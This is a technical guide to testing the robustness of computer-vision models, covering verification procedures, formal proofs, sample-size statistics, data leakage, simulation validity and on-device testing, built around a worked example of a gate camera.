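The scores deserve little weight. Berghoff and colleagues warn that they based the scores on intuition and experience because they had not yet worked out detailed scoring rules, which they planned to do within a year. They also scored the applications presented in ten talks and took the highest score for each cell. If one talk described a good robustness audit during the training of a medical system and another described one for a car in operation, the matrix would show high scores in both phases, although neither system had both audits. The matrix was meant to show what was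 possible in principle, and a typical system would score lower.

The layout is still useful because a developer can replace the scores with identifiers such as R4-OP-1 and look for empty cells. An empty cell under robustness in the operation row would mean that nobody had planned a way to detect the displaced camera.

### The 2025 framework for the EU AI Act

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) organises the checks by target rather than by life-cycle stage. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which examines processes and documents, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. Each has one or more of four targets: data, model, processes and final product. The paper uses these broad categories because life-cycle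 models vary between standards and often presuppose technical knowledge that lawyers and regulators may lack.

Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. Five of them cover robustness and safety: stress testing, drift detection, fault injection, simulated attacks, and checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The two controls in this group cover backup components and handing control to a person. None of the seven has a threshold, and none specifically requires measuring performance in rain or poor light. For stress testing, the assessor has to find out whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases". A failing camera could meet this criterion, just as it could satisfy Fraunhofer FOKUS's question about test reports.

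The framework is stronger on traceability. It includes a chart of who is responsible for each activity, version-controlled records, and a map from legal obligations to evidence. A separate activity requires robustness evidence to be traceable to requirements, risks and the intended purpose. These would complement the gate's table of criteria well.

Buscemi and colleagues worked with the Swedish manufacturer Scania to try the framework on a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. For robustness, they report stress tests with heavy simulated network traffic and synthetic attacks. Other entries are instructions, such as ensuring that the system falls back on simpler rules if the model fails. The case shows that a team can fill in the framework for a real product, but they do not report whether the product met its requirements.

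A robustness requirement is better divided by phase than by the four targets, because the targets don't specify when each check must be done. The distinction between controls and tests is still worth adding to the gate's table because it exposes weak evidence. The framework counts handing control to a person as a control, so an assessor could accept a document describing the attendant's emergency button. The gate's developer should also press the button while the gate is closing and measure how long the gate takes to stop.

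## Verification: testing the model against the criteria

Criterion R4-VER-1 allows the gate camera's model to miss 1 person in 2,000 in heavy rain. The tester still has to decide how to test this and how many images to use. There are four main procedures, and a pass means something different under each.

| Procedure | What the tester does | What a pass supports | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
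| Transformation test | Alters existing images with a formula, at set strengths | The model copes with the simulated perturbation at those strengths | Whether the real perturbation looks like the simulated one |
| Paired test | Photographs the same scene with and without the perturbation | The real perturbation does little harm in these scenes | Other scenes |
| Worst-case search | Looks for an alteration within a limit that causes an error | This search found no error | Whether a better search would |
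| Formal proof | Calculates what the model does for every alteration within a limit | No such alteration changes the answer for these images | Other images and other kinds of alteration |

### Altering images with a formula

A parameterised transformation changes an image by an amount the tester sets, such as a rotation by 5 degrees. A simple fog transformation replaces each pixel value x with t × x + (1 − t) × A, where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. For an object at distance d and visibility V, t is about e^(−3d/V).

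The gate's domain includes fog with a visibility of 50 to 1,000 m, so for a person 15 m away, t ranges from 0.41 to 0.96. Suppose a dark coat has a pixel value of 40, the wall behind it 160 and the fog 200. In the thickest fog, the coat becomes 135 and the wall 184, so the contrast falls from 120 to 49. The tester can therefore stop at 0.41, and should also try several values between 0.41 and 0.96.

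The method requires few resources, is exactly repeatable, and needs no new labels as long as the correct answer stays the same. Adding fog doesn't change the correct answer, but some other changes do. For example, mirroring a "keep right" sign turns it into a "keep left" sign. This kind of comparison, called metamorphic testing, checks a model's answers before and after a change with a known effect. Régnier and colleagues discuss it as a way of ensuring minimum coverage. Checking whether the formula's fog resembles real fog is part of validation.

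### Photographing the same scene twice

A tester can create the paired images mentioned earlier, which ISO/IEC calls "minimal pairs" in the draft of part 3, by photographing a dummy at the gate with a sprinkler off and then on. Daylight may change between shots, so it is better to alternate wet and dry pictures than to take all the dry ones in the morning.

If, out of n image pairs, the model is correct only on the unperturbed image in b pairs and only on the perturbed image in c pairs, the performance drop is (b − c) ÷ n. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n. In the earlier example with water drops (n = 200, b = 12, c = 2), the drop of 5 percentage points has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the true drop could be as large as 8 points (the upper limit with 95% confidence). If the developer has promised a drop of at most 6 points,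 this test does not yet show that the model meets that limit.

Pairing makes this result only slightly more precise, since two separate sets of 200 images with the same scores would have a standard error of 2.1 points. Its greater benefit is ruling out other explanations. On rainy days people wear darker clothes and the light is worse, so comparing rainy and dry footage mixes these effects with those of the rain.

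### Searching for the worst case

A tester who tries many versions of each image can average the results or count the image as failed if any version fails. Suppose the tester rotates each sign from −15 to +15 degrees in 1-degree steps, and the model misclassifies every sign at exactly one of the 31 angles. The model's average accuracy is then 97%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

Whether a criterion should use the average or the worst case depends on how the perturbation behaves in use. Raindrops move from frame to frame, so an average over drop patterns is informative. But a camera mounted 4 degrees off level stays that way for months, and a model that fails at that angle will fail the whole time. An attacker needs only one perturbation that makes the model fail. The criterion should therefore use the worst case for mounting errors and attacks.

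When a image change has only one or two parameters, the tester can try a fine grid of values. Changes to individual pixels have too many combinations for that, so attack algorithms use the network's calculations to choose which changes to try. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the model towards a wrong answer. It changes each value slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Since it can get stuck, testers restart it from different random changes.

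An error found by projected gradient descent (PGD) proves that the model is not robust for that image, but a search that finds no error is much weaker evidence that it is robust. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose tasks contain errors planted so that PGD has difficulty finding them. For another benchmark, the creators ran PGD for 100 steps from 1,000 starting points to remove images with errors. A criterion should specify the algorithm, the number of steps and the number of restarts, because otherwise a developer can pass by searching less.

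### An early case: traffic signs

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) is an early study, involving Germany's BSI, that combined transformation tests with a worst-case measure. It examined two classifiers for the 43 kinds of traffic sign in a public German dataset, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The "pre-trained" network had first learned from a large general image collection and classified 99.0% of signs correctly. The "self-trained" network was smaller, learned only from signs, and classified 97.4% correctly.

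The perturbations included noise, blur, rotation, shifting, scaling and changes of colour. They also included two kinds of pixel change, one that alters a few pixels by any amount (L₀) and one that alters all pixels by a limited amount (L∞). The robustness score is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every tested version of a perturbation, counting only images that it labels correctly when unperturbed. A score of 95% for the self-trained network would therefore mean that it labels 92.5% of all signs correctly under every tested version.

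Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, brightness and hue. Their training images had included random rotations and colour changes, which probably helped. The self-trained network failed on more than a third of images under L₀ changes. It withstood about half of the L∞ changes, while the pre-trained network withstood almost none. The pre-trained network was more accurate on average, so choosing by average accuracy would have meant picking the network that was less robust to L∞ changes.

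More realistic perturbations also lowered the scores. Both networks did much worse when a perturbation brightened some parts of a sign and darkened others than when it changed the brightness of the whole image evenly, and their robustness to stickers was very low.

Combining perturbations revealed further errors. The model scored 94.7% on shifted images, 93.0% on scaled images and 85.5% on images that were both shifted and scaled. At most 12.3% of the images (5.3% + 7.0%) failed under shifting or scaling alone, but 14.5% failed under the combination. If the ranges were the same in all three tests, at least 2.2% of the images failed only when the two changes were combined. With a threshold of 90%, the model would have passed both single tests and failed the combined one.

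The study set no such threshold, so it measured robustness without verifying a requirement. Its article also gives only worst-case scores for the perturbed images, so it is unclear whether a failed sign was misread at one angle or at most of them. Berghoff and colleagues themselves suggest plotting results across the whole range of a perturbation and call for concrete test criteria.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. Alagarswamy and colleagues added requirements with a permitted error, and the worked example below is based on their rain test on 2,580 images. Ordinary accuracy is no longer the main difficulty. *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep networks classify most signs correctly, with few errors remaining. The largest change has been in formal proof, which in 2021 Berghoff and colleagues considered unusable for state-of-the-art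 vision models.

### Proving that no small change matters

The usual property to prove is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x. With the L∞ distance, x′ is within ε of x if no pixel value differs by more than ε. An ε of 1/255 allows each pixel value to change by at most one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

In part 2, ISO/IEC describes three steps. The developer writes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The requirement can be posed as a closed question ("is the variation under this threshold?") or an open one ("what is the largest stable domain?"). A test criterion needs a closed question, because an open one has no pass mark.

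A proof of local robustness covers one image and others close to it, so a proof for one photograph of a pedestrian does not extend to a photograph taken the next day. A proof of global robustness would cover all possible inputs. This is feasible for some aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs with a physical meaning, but nobody can specify the set of all pictures of a person at a gate.

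Many verifiers calculate with ranges. Suppose pixel a lies between 9 and 11 and pixel b between 1 and 3. One neuron computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the network outputs "person" if the first result minus the second is above 0.5.

1. The first neuron's range is 10 to 14 and the second's is 6 to 10.
2. The difference therefore seems to lie between 10 − 10 = 0 and 14 − 6 = 8. Since 0 is below 0.5, the result is inconclusive.
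3. In fact the difference is always 2b, which is at least 2. The ranges were too wide because the calculation treated the two neurons as unrelated.
4. The verifier splits the ranges of a and b in half and repeats the calculation for the four combinations. The lowest possible difference is now 1, which proves the answer "person".

Splitting always helps here, but a real network can require an enormous number of splits. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best programs have converged on a refined version of this method that runs on graphics processors.

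### How large a model can be

In the 2025 competition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, had these results on vision networks:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual network for 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Two residual networks for 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
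| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16, an older classifier of full-size photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Three traffic sign networks with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |

VGG-16's 138 million parameters overstate the size of network that verifiers could handle, because some of its tasks let only a single pixel change. The transformers are much smaller, yet 75 of their 200 cases remained undecided, so the type of network matters as well as its size. The shares are also not typical of ordinary images, because several benchmarks excluded images whose robustness was easy to prove. These results suggest that in 2025 general-purpose verifiers could often handle networks with a few million parameters and images of about 64 by 64 pixels, if the permitted changes were very small.

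The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was still VGG-16 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Robustness can be proven for much larger models if the developer designs them for proof from the start, by limiting how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a paper from the same year, LipNeXt, on scaling this approach to billion-parameter models. But a developer cannot apply this approach to an ordinary detector that is already finished. As the title of the citing paper indicates, proven robustness can also vary greatly between training runs that differ only in their random starting values, so a retrained model needs new proofs.

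For the gate, the kind of change the proof covers is a more serious limitation than the size of the model. Fog moves the coat in the earlier example from 40 to 135, which is 95 steps, so a proof for one step does not cover it. No model could meet the requirement if ε were raised to 95 steps, because with only 60 steps the coat and the wall could both take the value 100, and the person would disappear. The developer would instead have to prove robustness to the fog formula, in which only t varies.

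Researchers have begun to verify physical changes of this kind. One benchmark in the 2025 competition concerns a moving indoor camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 94 of its 100 tasks, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with changes of perspective for traffic signs and airport runways, but its runway images had to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current verifiers. If the gate camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide, reducing it to 32 pixels wide would leave a person at 15 m less than 2 pixels tall.

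Verifiers also give wrong results. Every task in SoundnessBench has a counterexample, but in 2025 two verifiers reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the 50 tasks. Developers should therefore first test a verifier on problems with known answers. They will have more verifiers to choose from, since a team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to build the 2026 runner-up in two months.

Rounding can also affect a result. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that caused an error on one computer but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software used to check such counterexamples. A proof for the gate should likewise cover the rounded network that runs inside the camera. Even then, it can only supplement R4-VER-1, which is about real people in real rain.

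### How many images a claim takes

A sample can make a model look better or worse than it is, so the tester has to limit the risk of passing an inadequate model and the risk of failing a good one. The significance level is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold passes, often set at 5%. Power is the chance that a model better than the threshold by a specified amount passes, often set at 80%.

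Suppose the criterion requires accuracy above 90% (p₀) and the developer believes that the model achieves 92% (p₁). The number of images needed is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.842 to the 80% power. The result is about 1,300 images, of which the model must get roughly 91.4% right. A measured accuracy of 91% would not be enough, even though it is above 90%. The closer the model is to the threshold, the more images the test takes. With a true accuracy of 94% about 300 would do, while 91% would require about 5,400.

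The library camera's criterion looks weak by this standard. The camera passed with 384 of 400 passages correct, or 96% against a threshold of 95%. A camera with a true accuracy of 95% would do at least that well about one time in five. The result supports only the claim that accuracy is above 94%, so the criterion should have specified a confidence level as well as a percentage.

Verifying a lower failure rate takes more images. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failure in n images is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 images. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 images can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of images needed is 3 divided by the permitted rate.

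A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 images without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model must fail on no more than about one in 13,400 images. The tester can instead plan to use about 4,750 images and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence. For a model that fails on 0.03% of images, this raises the chance of passing from 41% to 58%.

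The tester has to choose between these plans before testing starts, because starting with 3,000 images and adding 1,750 only after a failure gives an inadequate model a second chance to pass. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Many criteria at once

The gate's table of pairs lists 20 conditions. Suppose each condition had its own accuracy threshold of 90%, the model's true accuracy were 92% in every condition, and each test used 1,300 images and had 80% power. If the results are independent, the probability that the model passes all 20 tests is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A developer who planned each test separately would almost certainly have to reject an adequate model.

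An 80% chance of passing all 20 tests requires a power of 98.9% in each. That takes about 3,100 images per condition, or 62,000 in total instead of 26,000. Improving the model may take less effort. A model with a true accuracy of 94% in every condition would pass all 20 tests more than 99% of the time with the original 1,300 images per condition.

The significance level needs no correction for multiple tests as long as the model must pass every test. A model that is at the threshold in one condition passes that test at most 5% of the time, so it cannot pass the whole set more often. A correction is needed when one success is enough. If a developer tests 20 inadequate versions of a model on separate samples and releases any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new images for each.

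For the gate's real threshold of 1 in 2,000, each of the 20 conditions would need the 6,000 passages mentioned earlier, or 120,000 in total. A more realistic plan reserves the full test for the most dangerous conditions and screens the others with 59 images each. No miss in 59 images shows that the miss rate is below 5%, which is enough to reveal a serious weakness. Even a model that misses only 1 person in 10,000 has an 11% chance of at least one miss across 20 screening tests. The plan must therefore also state what follows a miss, such as a larger test of that condition on new images.

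### Copies of one photograph

All these calculations assume independent images. Adding 100 different rain patterns to each of 30 photographs produces 3,000 images, but they are not independent. If a photograph shows a person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, the model may miss them in all 100 copies. In the extreme case where the model either succeeds on every copy of a photograph or fails on every copy, the tester has only 30 independent results. If none of them is a failure, they show a failure rate below 9.5%, whereas 3,000 independent results without a failure would show a rate below 0.1%.

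If each photograph has m copies and their results have a correlation of ρ, N images provide about as much information as N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones. For 1,300 images, consisting of 10 copies each of 130 photographs, and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 236 independent images. The same applies to successive video frames and to one employee walking through the gate 500 times. The safest approach is to calculate one result per photograph or person and count those results as the sample size.

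The 45 traffic sign tasks in the 2025 competition were a small sample, since they came from only nine images, each tested with five values of ε. A counterexample for a small ε also counts for the larger ones on the same image. The 43 refutations are therefore good evidence about those nine images but weak evidence about traffic signs in general.

Copies are still useful for comparing perturbations. The draft of part 3 gives the example of adding two kinds of noise to the same dataset. Since the underlying images are the same, a difference in the results must come from the noise.

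### Averages that hide a failure

An average over classes can hide a failure, just as the miss rate for all pedestrians hid the missed children. A classifier that misreads every stop sign but no other sign is still right on 97.7% of signs if all 43 kinds are equally common. Averages over severities have the same problem. A model with accuracies of 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 61% at five increasing rain rates averages 90%, so it would meet a 90% threshold while misreading 39% of signs in the heaviest rain.

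Separate thresholds for every class and severity would prevent this, but 43 classes at five severities make 215 combinations. At 1,300 images each, the test would need almost 280,000 images. The developer can reduce that number by grouping signs according to the harm of misreading them, keeping stop signs and parking signs in separate groups.

Looking for the worst of the 215 results is also useful for finding problems, but unreliable for deciding whether the model passes. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 95% everywhere and the tester has 50 images per combination. Two or three combinations will then score 86% or lower by chance. The tester should retest those combinations on new images, because the same images would give the same low scores.

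## Validation: checking that the tests represent real use

A model that meets R4-VER-1 may still fail at the gate. The people there may differ from those in the recordings, real rain may be harder to see through than simulated rain, and the gate may stop too late even when the model detects the person. Validation has to rule out these problems before release.

### Sampling at random from the domain of use

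The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz have taken a strict position on what makes test data representative. Their first audit catalogue, which Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, presented, covered only low-risk models that learn from labelled examples. Two years later, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, objected that the draft AI Act demanded a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They wanted every assessment to start from "functional trustworthiness", which requires:

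- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough to draw random samples from it;
- minimum performance requirements derived from the risk;
- a statistical test of these requirements on independent random samples from the domain.

Nessler and colleagues argue that calling a test set "sufficiently representative" is meaningless unless it was sampled at random from a well-defined domain after the model was trained. Developers cannot tune a model, even unintentionally, to images that have not yet been sampled. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once a company's sales depend on such a set, nobody can rule out that information about it leaks into training.

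The current catalogue, described by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, divides the domain definition into three parts. For the gate, they might read:

1. **Origin of the images:** people and vehicles at this gate, day and night, throughout the year.
2. **Technical conditions:** this camera model, 3 m above the ground, with automatic exposure.
3. **Sampling procedure:** passages drawn at random from a full year of footage.

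The sampling procedure matters because accuracy depends on the mix of test images, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. In Schweighofer and colleagues' example, a system looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, the system can reach 80% accuracy while misjudging every red part. On a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to reach 80%.

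Since people may interpret a written definition differently, Schweighofer and colleagues rely on the "average informed user", a concept similar to the average consumer in product liability cases. An auditor could apply this by giving several people from outside the project the gate's definition and 50 images, and asking which images belong in the domain. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague to sample from.

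### Data leakage and other faults found in audits

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits but do not report how often each occurred. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although customers would use it all over Europe. Some domain definitions omitted the technical details of the recording setup. Other developers imitated some operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them, so the real conditions appeared in neither training nor testing.

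Data leakage is harder to spot. It occurs when information about the test images or their correct answers reaches the model or its developers and makes the test result too good. One example from the audits is putting frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. Another is adjusting the whole dataset, for instance by normalising its values, before splitting it.

The white paper also describes a model for detecting pneumonia. Its developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets, so the same patients appeared in both. The model memorised features of individual patients. When the developers later split the data by patient, measured performance fell.

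For the gate, the developer should keep all recordings of one person, and all recordings of one storm, on the same side of the split between training and test data. If all the pictures with people come from one camera and the empty ones from another, the model can learn to tell the cameras apart instead of detecting people.

Information about a robustness test can also leak into training through the perturbation. If a developer uses the same formula to add fog to the training and test images, the test partly measures whether the model has learned the formula. The test should use images taken in real fog, or at least fog from a different simulator.

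### Why random samples are not enough

A random sample contains rare conditions only about as often as they occur. If one passage in 2,000 takes place in snow with the lamps out, a random sample of 1,000 passages has a 61% chance of containing none. Researchers also have few real images of bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a public test set, Foggy Driving, with only 101 images. Even if those images were a random sample of foggy scenes, a perfect score on them would show only that a model's error rate in such scenes is below about 3%.

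The ISO/IEC draft of part 3 allows developers to build datasets for particular perturbations by selecting, generating or transforming images. Developers must document and justify how they build these datasets, and the images of normal conditions must still represent the domain of use.

A constructed test set can also isolate the cause of a failure by changing one condition in a scene and keeping the rest the same. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) describes synthetic scenes for testing drone detectors, with each bad-weather scene matched to the same scene in clear weather. Snow lowered the detectors' average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms, by 8.1 percentage points and raised the share of drones missed by 15.8 points. Fog lowered average precision by 6.2 points and raised the share missed by 12.7 points. Real snow and fog might have a larger or smaller effect.

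Nessler and colleagues are right that a constructed test set cannot show how often a system will fail in use. But it can show that the gate camera fails in snow, which a random sample may not reveal. They also accept drawing more samples from critical regions, and even using some synthetic samples, if precise mathematical arguments support this for the application.

### Sampling within each condition

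The simplest way to combine the two approaches is stratified sampling. The tester draws passages at random within each condition, then weights each result by how often that condition occurs. An early version of the gate's model might give these results:

| Condition | Share of passages in use | Passages tested | People missed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 90% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
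| Rain | 8% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Snow | 2% | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |

The estimated miss rate in use is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.08 × 1.0% + 0.02 × 4.0% = 0.34%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 52 in 3,000, or 1.7%, which is about five times too high.

A simple random sample of 3,000 passages would include only about 60 in snow. The standard error of the miss rate in snow, where the model misses one person in 25, would then be 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.6. The overall miss rate would be only slightly more precise, with a standard error of 0.11 points instead of 0.13, which does not justify the less precise estimate for snow.

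To justify the weights, the developer should combine weather records with counts of passages, because fewer people may walk through the gate when it rains. If 4% of passages took place in snow and 88% in dry weather, the overall miss rate would be 0.42% instead of 0.34%, but the results for the individual conditions would stay the same.

Some conditions are too rare to sample. The tester can stage them, for example with a dummy and a sprinkler, but should report those results separately because staged scenes are not a random sample of real ones.

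### Simulated and real perturbations compared

Simulation is the cheapest way to fill the gaps, but it works only if it affects the model as the real condition does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined this for models that label every pixel, for example as "road" or "car". They tested each model on clear street scenes altered by 15 kinds of artificial perturbation, and on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog.

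Models that did well on the artificial perturbations also tended to do well on the real photographs, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. It was lowest, at 0.27, between artificial brightness and real night, which is unsurprising because the brightness perturbation makes pictures lighter. Performance on artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than performance on artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

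A high correlation helps in choosing between models but not in deciding whether one is good enough. If three models scored 60, 70 and 80 in simulated fog and 30, 40 and 50 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but every simulated score would be 30 points too high. Agnihotri and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to relative comparisons.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared the scores themselves. They recorded real bad conditions on about 700 km of roads in Beijing and used existing simulation programs to imitate them on clear images. A camera-based car detector, trained only on clear images, achieved the following average precision (out of 100):

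| Condition | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 |
| Blur | 15.0 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 |

The simulated score was higher than the real score in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and in fog it was about three to four times as high. The real and simulated images show different scenes, which may explain part of the gap. The detector was weak, apparently scoring about 39 on unaltered images, so a better one might give different results.

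Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the real score. Only 4 of the 15 comparisons meet this standard, three of them in light snow. The standard also treats errors in both directions alike, although a simulation that is too harsh creates extra work for the developer and one that is too mild can let an unsafe model pass.

The physical realism of the simulated weather needs a separate check, because comparing scores does not measure it. Xia and colleagues check artificial rain by the size and speed of its drops, the real rain rate it corresponds to, and the sensor's response. They measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. The two best paths through it corresponded to real rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3 mm/h. The drops on these paths scored only 0.43 and 0.46 for realism, where 1 is a perfect match, so a precise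 rain rate does not guarantee realistic drops. The sensor check uses lidar, so the gate's developer would have to repeat it with a camera.

### A criterion for accepting a simulation

The library's people counter may miscount at most 5% of passages in low sun. Its developer has recorded only a few positions of the sun and wants to simulate the rest. A suitable criterion for accepting the simulation is:

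*simulated error rate + upper limit of the gap ≤ permitted error rate*

The gap is the real error rate minus the simulated one, measured under conditions for which both real and simulated images exist. Its upper 95% confidence limit allows for chance. If that limit is below zero, the developer should use zero, so that a harsh simulation does not lower the estimated real error rate.

In the recordings with real low sun, the counter got 16 of 400 passages wrong (4%). Suppose it gets 12 of 400 wrong (3%) when the developer adds simulated glare to ordinary daylight recordings. The gap is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1.3, so its upper limit is 1 + 1.645 × 1.3, or about 3.1 points. For a sun position that exists only in simulation, the counter may therefore get at most 5% − 3.1% = 1.9% of passages wrong. With 1,600 passages of each kind and the same error rates, the upper limit of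 the gap would fall to 2.1 points and the permitted simulated error rate would rise to 2.9%. (This assumes that the simulated test is large enough for its own uncertainty to be negligible.)

The criterion is valid only under certain conditions:

- The developer compares real and simulated images of similar scenes, using the model version intended for release.
- The comparison covers both ends of the simulated range and at least one point between them, and the largest gap counts.
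- A measurement, such as the sun's elevation or the rain rate at the camera, links each simulated strength to a real one.
- The developer fixes the confidence level and the points of comparison before seeing the results.

The simulation is useful for sun positions between the recorded ones. When the developer has enough real recordings, testing on them directly is simpler and more convincing.

Simulation therefore also cannot replace real passages for the gate's threshold of 1 in 2,000. The developer would have to show that the gap is smaller than 0.05 percentage points, which takes about as many real passages as testing the model on them directly. For the gate, simulation is better suited to finding weaknesses that the tester can then check with real rain.

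### Testing on the target hardware

Fitting a network onto a camera's chip often means rounding its numbers from 32 bits to 8, which leaves only 256 possible values. The software that runs the network may also do the calculations in a different order. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out that the resulting small numerical differences change an answer only if the model was close to choosing another one. They are therefore likely to matter more in fog than in clear weather, because in fog the model may score "person" only slightly higher than "no person".

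Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, measured this on five sizes of a detector called YOLO12. With 16-bit numbers, almost nothing changed. With 8-bit numbers, average precision fell even on clean images. The scores for altered images below follow from their reported percentage drops:

| Model and alteration | Clean, 32-bit | Altered, 32-bit | Clean, 8-bit | Altered, 8-bit |
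| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest model, medium blur | 40.5 | 35.2 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| Largest model, medium noise | 55.1 | 40.1 | 52.0 | 34.0 |

Noise lowered the largest model's score by 27% from its clean score at 32 bits and by 35% at 8 bits, so the conversion to 8 bits made it less robust to noise. Blur lowered the smallest model's score by 13% in both versions. A limit on the relative drop alone would therefore miss the fall in that model's score on blurred images, from 35.2 at 32 bits to 28.9 at 8 bits.

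The effect of lower numerical precision on robustness is hard to predict for a particular model. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on four datasets with 23 kinds of perturbation. It measured robustness by how much the counting error grew, as a percentage of the error on clean images. The median change in this figure was 0.04 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and 1.91 with 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits, robustness improved in 60 of 104 comparisons and worsened in 44, a split that could be due to chance. On two of the four datasets, the model with the lowest error under perturbation at 32 bits was no longer the best at 8 bits. A team should therefore choose between models after converting them to the precision they will run at.

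Neither study establishes how a model performs inside a camera. Karimov and colleagues used a desktop graphics card, while Hasan and Peng measured accuracy on a server and used a small device only to measure speed and energy use.

Changing the software that runs a network can matter as much as changing the precision. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports that the same image classifier classified 76.6% of images correctly with one such program and 72.0% with two others. Detectors may need particular care, because *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found that their results varied more between programs than those of models that label every pixel. The main causes were unsupported operations and differences in how the software sorted candidate boxes and resolved ties.

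The camera also processes the image before the model receives it. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of mobile devices in which 14 to 17% of images were classified differently on different devices, partly because of image compression and processing. Loading stored test images onto the gate camera's chip would not reveal such differences, since those images bypass the lens, the automatic exposure and the compression.

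The gate's developer should therefore test in two stages before release. In the first, the developer runs the stored test images on the camera's chip and checks every criterion again with its original threshold. Each retest after a failure needs new images, as in verification. The images used to choose the range of the 8-bit numbers must not come from the test set, because that would be another form of data leakage.

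The second stage tests whether the assembled gate stops in time for a dummy in real or artificial rain. If the camera's chip takes 0.4 seconds per image instead of 0.1, a gate closing at 0.3 m/s travels another 9 cm before it can react, even though the model's answers are the same. The operator should also run a trial of several weeks with the usual staff and drivers, because stored images cannot show whether false alarms will lead somebody to switch the camera off.

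## Operation and monitoring: checking that the requirement still holds

After release, the gate camera processes thousands of images for which nobody has recorded the correct answer. If it misses a person who steps aside in time, its log shows an empty gateway, as it would if nobody had been there. The release threshold of 1 missed person in 2,000 still applies, but the operator usually cannot measure the miss rate directly.

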